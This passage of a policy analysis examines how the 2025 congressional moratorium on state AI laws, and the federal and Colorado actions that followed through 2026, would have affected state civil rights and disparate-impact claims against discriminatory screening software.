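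The list of examples left out civil rights law, but R Street counted it among the exempt general laws. The Leadership Conference's warning that the compromise would still block state civil rights statutes was too broad. A law that forbids landlords from rejecting tenants because they are Black puts no special burden on software, and a court would be very unlikely to find its burden undue.

Disparate impact claims would have been more vulnerable to preemption. Disparate impact is liability for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended the harm. These claims depend on statistics, and software that applies one formula to thousands of applicants produces much better statistics than a manager who makes a few decisions a month. A software company could have argued that the law therefore fell disproportionately on automated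 systems. That argument might well have failed, since the law applies to all practices equally, but the compromise gave companies a basis for making it.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes a coalition of over 130 organisations as saying that states would have to prove there was no such burden. The clause did not specify who had to prove what, so courts would also have had to decide that.

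### A hypothetical tenant

Suppose a landlord rejects a Black applicant because a screening program gave her a low score. She believes the program rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants who are equally likely to pay the rent. She sues under her state's general fair housing law, which covers disparate impact. Separately, the state tries to enforce a law requiring an annual bias audit of tenant-screening software. Assume the state has accepted the new broadband money, so the Senate versions of the moratorium apply to it.

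| Version | The tenant's lawsuit | The state's audit requirement |
|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | Probably survives, if the court treats the exceptions as alternatives and accepts that choosing tenants by hand is a comparable function | Blocked, unless breaking it is a crime |
| Senate, 5 June | More likely to survive, because the comparable functions test no longer applies, though "and" remains a risk | Blocked, even if breaking it is a crime |
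| Compromise, 29 June | Probably survives, but the landlord can argue that the law puts an undue or disproportionate burden on the software | Blocked |

The House version exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Oddly, a state could therefore have kept its audit law in force by making it harsher, with landlords facing prosecution instead of a civil fine.

A state could also have tried requiring audits of every method of choosing tenants, including paper forms. R Street predicted that states would "contort" the exception in this way to regulate AI without naming it. Such a law would have had a better chance of surviving the moratorium, but it would have created paperwork for small landlords who use no software.

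Losing the audit would have made the lawsuit harder to bring. The tenant knows her own score but not how the program treated other people, and a published audit could give her a reason to sue. The moratorium would therefore most predictably have harmed civil rights enforcement by reducing the available evidence, though the right to sue would probably have survived.

### What federal law would have left

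The moratorium would not have affected federal law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans it in housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans it in lending. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects disabled people at work and in public services and businesses. The hypothetical tenant could have sued under the Fair Housing Act even if the landlord had defeated her state claim.

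State law often prohibits discrimination that federal law allows. Brody gives the example of a shop that turns away women, which federal law permits and most states forbid. Many states also protect tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but the Fair Housing Act does not. A program that gives lower scores to voucher holders could therefore violate state law without violating federal law.

Protection for gay and transgender people varies more. Democratic senators introduced a resolution on 30 June 2025 stating that 19 states had no explicit ban on discrimination against them in housing, 22 had none in public accommodations such as shops and hotels, and 30 had none in credit (Congressional Record, 2025). A broad reading of the moratorium would have put the other states' protections in doubt. The loss would have been smaller in employment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that federal law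 already bans job discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

Disparate impact matters especially for AI because software has no intentions to prove, and the company using it may not know that it treats groups differently. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* describes D.K., a Deaf Indigenous applicant in Colorado who was denied a fair chance at a job by an employer's AI video software, apparently without anyone meaning to exclude her. Under disparate impact law, an employer can defend such software by showing that it is necessary for the business, but the employer still loses if it ignored a less harmful alternative.

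The federal government had begun to abandon disparate impact liability before the House voted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it "to the maximum degree possible" and to repeal their rules on it. The Justice Department repealed its own rules without taking public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' summary of a paper by the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains.

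The department went further in June 2026, issuing two formal legal opinions cited in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026). One addresses whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. The other concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not create disparate-impact liability."

These opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress confirmed disparate impact claims under Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Workers and tenants can still bring such cases themselves, but they have largely lost a federal agency willing to investigate and sue for them. That loss matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer or do not know that software rejected them.

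A change in federal enforcement policy weakens one of the supporters' main reassurances. Frazier and Thierer wrote that federal agencies would keep their authority to enforce laws against discrimination, and cited a joint statement in which the heads of four agencies said they would apply existing law to automated systems. Those officials had served under President Biden. By the time Frazier and Thierer wrote, the agencies still had the authority, but President Trump had told them not to use it against unintentional discrimination, the kind that software is most likely to produce.

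DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that New Jersey adopted formal rules on disparate impact and that New York amended its human rights law in December 2025 so that a practice can be unlawful because of its "discriminatory effect," even without discriminatory intent. Both states' rules apply to employers whether or not they use AI. Under the moratorium, an employer facing a claim over its hiring software could have argued that even these general rules were unenforceable.

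## Why the Senate removed it and how the dispute continued

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025, so no court had to decide what it meant. Republican worries about children, performers and the powers of the states probably decided the outcome, while the civil rights groups mostly reinforced Democrats' existing opposition. Members of Congress and the White House have since tried several times to block state AI laws, but Congress has not yet agreed to do so. Colorado, however, repealed its AI Act, one of the main laws the groups had defended, before it took effect.

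### The last two days

Blackburn and Cruz announced their five-year compromise on Sunday 29 June. Blackburn abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews). On Monday night she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her explanation that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass an online child safety law and a privacy law before it blocked states from regulating AI.

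The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

The 99–1 margin makes the opposition look broader than it was. After the deal failed, Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names. Axios reported that she asked for a recorded vote instead. Cruz then voted to remove his own provision. By then, any senator who voted to keep it would have been defending a provision its sponsor had abandoned, while Republican leaders were hurrying to pass the budget bill before the 4 July recess.

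The real contest was much closer. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had spoken against the moratorium since the Senate took it up. If every Democrat had joined those four, they would have had 51 votes, enough to strike it without Cruz. If Blackburn had stayed with the compromise, they would have had only 50, and a tied vote to strike fails. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" with her support, according to Sentinel Colorado (2025). That looks exaggerated, but it might have passed narrowly, so her change of mind may have been decisive.

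The moratorium would also have faced trouble in the House, which had passed the bill by a single vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would not vote for the final bill if it still contained the moratorium.

### What the letters contributed

Some of the civil rights groups' words reached senators through *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a set of quotations that Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee circulated. The Democrats included a passage from the Leadership Conference but put it fifth, after 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The passage they chose is about denied health care, sexual imagery made without consent, and scams against older people, and does not mention race. They were evidently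 trying to persuade Republicans and seem to have thought that other messengers and other harms would work better.

Cruz attributed more influence to the groups. He said "outside interests" had opposed the deal, and blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted "to use blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". This is weak evidence of their influence. Sentinel Colorado noted that Cruz left out the many Republican state officials who had also objected. As a Republican senator, he had an obvious reason to blame the left instead of his own party's governors. One of them, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had led the governors' letter to Congress and publicly credited Blackburn with the victory.

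Blackburn did not mention discrimination in her statement. She had accepted a compromise whose list of protected laws left out civil rights law, which suggests that protecting it was not a condition of her support. She withdrew from the compromise when she concluded that it did not protect the people she had meant it to protect. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms were also lobbying senators, and their concerns were much closer to hers.

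The letters may have had more influence on Democrats. The Leadership Conference and its allies had told senators that no rewrite could make the moratorium acceptable, and the coalition had said it would count a vote for the compromise against any senator who cast one. This could have discouraged Democrats from offering their support in exchange for further exceptions. It would have made little difference if no Democrat was tempted to do so, which is quite possible because the party opposed the whole tax and spending bill that contained the moratorium.

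Records of who contacted Blackburn's office on 29 and 30 June, and what they objected to, would show whether civil rights groups had any part in her decision. The dates of the other Republican opponents' first objections would show whether they came after the governors' letter, after the broadband dispute, or earlier. Accounts from Democratic offices could show whether anyone considered a deal and why they rejected it. Without such records, the safest conclusion is that the civil rights groups belonged to a coalition that won, and that its Republican members had more influence over the votes in doubt.

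### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on whether the country should have a national AI strategy or follow California. The technology centre of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) sent the subcommittee a letter asking for the same five federal safeguards it had requested in May. The centre also objected to "[p]reempting state laws in favor of weaker federal ones", which it had not addressed in its May letter. By September a weak federal law looked like a more realistic threat than no federal law.

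In November some congressional leaders tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach measures that might fail alone. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) has about 250 signatories, including the Leadership Conference, up from 141 on the May letter, and reuses much of that letter. The 7 December text of the defence bill left preemption out.

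President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directed federal agencies to review and challenge those laws, threatened states' broadband funding, and directed White House advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt them. It singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination. Eight civil rights leaders, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Derrick Johnson of the NAACP and Al Sharpton of the National Action Network, replied in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The statement gives the order's number as 14179, which is the number of an earlier AI order from January 2025. The correct number is 14365, according to the law firm Proskauer.

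The leaders' main legal argument was that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and that the president implicitly conceded this when his order called for new legislation. They were right that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, but they stated the rule a little too narrowly, because federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations if Congress has given them the power.

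They also cited a poll in which 81% of voters, and 78% of Republicans, agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording is leading, and it describes the 2025 moratorium better than the order. The order pressured states by threatening them with lawsuits and the loss of money, and Colorado was the first state to face that pressure.

### What became of the Colorado AI Act

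Colorado politicians had doubts about the state's AI Act before the federal government intervened. Companies had criticised it, and Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024. He called a special session in August 2025 to revise it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Legislators could not agree, so they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates and others, which proposed a replacement in March, according to Davis Polk (2026).

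On 9 April xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways:

- It required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact based on characteristics such as race and sex.
- It exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

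If the first argument is right and a state may not require a company to avoid unintentional disparate impact in its software, a defendant could use the same reasoning to challenge older state laws that hold employers and landlords liable for such impact.

The court never ruled on these arguments. On 27 April it approved an agreement under which the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would hold off enforcement, and on 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the old act was "never implemented".

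The replacement drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the required impact assessments and risk management programmes, but it keeps several rights for individuals. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. However, the business must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

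A rejected tenant in Colorado would therefore learn more about her own case than she would have before, but not whether the program rejects Black applicants more often than similar white applicants. The landlord would no longer have a specific duty to find out. She could still sue under Colorado's general anti-discrimination law, which, according to the replacement law, applies to decisions influenced by software. A court would divide liability between the landlord and the developer according to fault, and neither could use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

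Not all civil rights advocates saw this as a defeat. A representative of the ACLU of Colorado testified in favor of the replacement, according to a committee record of the Colorado General Assembly (2026). By then the realistic alternatives were another delay or a long court fight over the original law.

Federal pressure probably hastened a retreat that Colorado would have made anyway, at least in part, though its effect is hard to judge. The working group had published its proposal before xAI sued, and Polis had wanted a narrower law for two years. But the executive order was four months old when the lawsuit began, and legislators passed the replacement within two weeks of introducing it.

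Weiser may also be unable to enforce the replacement when it takes effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) covers any law that replaced the AI Act in the same session. It bars Weiser from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Lawyers have disagreed about when xAI must make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) instead counts from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking. The second reading fits the order better, because the order gives xAI 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old law or its replacement.

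The difference matters because the rules were still in draft when Weiser's office held its hearing on 26 October. If he adopted them on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the court ruled on 1 March, he could not pursue any violation from before 16 March, even though the law would have been in force since 1 January. Businesses might also expect leniency after that. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes Weiser's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wanted a firmer promise, such as a delay of at least twelve months.

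The narrower law did not satisfy the Trump administration. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the Colorado law at the centre of the statement had already been replaced, but the FTC argued that the replacement raised many of the same concerns. As Arnold & Porter explain it, the FTC's theory is that liability for discrimination pushes developers to alter their models' outputs in ways that could mislead customers. Federal law already bans deceptive practices, so it may preempt the state law.

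This theory goes further than the moratorium's supporters did in 2025. The liability the FTC objected to comes from Colorado's general anti-discrimination law, the kind of law that Frazier and Thierer had said would survive. A proposed policy statement does not bind courts, and a judge might well reject the argument. Still, the proposal suggests that the civil rights groups had reason to distrust assurances that general laws were safe.

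Texas narrowed its AI bill before passing it, so that a discrimination claim requires intent. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that stops employers from using automated decision-making as a defence to discrimination claims, and lets courts count bias testing in the employer's favour. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to.

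### New proposals in Congress

By 2026 supporters of preemption were asking for less. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which a group of organisations sent to Congress on 28 January, called for a temporary and targeted measure while Congress wrote a national framework. The signatories repeated the argument that conflicting rules hurt start-ups most, and added that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers. They said existing laws would continue to apply. But they did not say how long preemption should last or which state laws it should cover, the questions that had divided Blackburn and Cruz.

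In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was aimed at laws on the development of AI, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported, and supporters said states could still regulate how people used AI. Unlike the moratorium, it also included some federal rules, such as transparency requirements for the largest developers.

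More than 130 signatories rejected the draft in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They included some members of the Leadership Conference, such as UnidosUS and the Service Employees International Union, but not the Conference itself. They argued that development and use cannot be separated, because a company often has to change how it trains a model to change what the model does. One of their examples was an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race.

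They have better examples than that one. A lender can stop using a discriminatory algorithm without retraining it, so a ban on discriminatory lending regulates the lender's conduct more than the model's development. General civil rights laws, and even bias audit requirements for landlords and employers, would probably have been safer under this draft than under the moratorium. Duties on the companies that build the software would have been at greater risk.

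The signatories' argument about litigation was stronger. Companies could claim that almost any AI law regulates development, and an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years arguing the point. The signatories wrote that preemption could therefore succeed without winning in court. Brody had made a similar prediction about the moratorium, though a three-year measure would leave less time for such delays.

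On 16 July the coalition and 29 other organisations wrote to a commission of House Democrats that was preparing AI policy. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asked for legislation without any preemption. The groups also wanted mandatory bias testing, a right for individuals to sue, and a statute making both developers and users of AI liable for disparate impact, which the coalition's 2025 lists of federal safeguards had not mentioned. They now argued that if victims had to prove intent, companies would have a reason not to find out whether their systems discriminated. They wanted both the FTC and the states to enforce the law, two weeks after the FTC had proposed its statement against Colorado's law. A new statute would help them less if the agency's leaders did not want to enforce it.

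The letter cites a poll, run with the coalition's own technology centre, in which 75% of people said companies should have to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The groups reported strong support in both parties, but Republicans in Congress have shown little sign of agreeing. The letter went only to Democrats.

A week later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It covered only the developers of the most advanced models, and set national standards for audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because of the bill's narrow scope, its standards would probably have overlapped little with state laws on software that screens tenants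 and job applicants. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).
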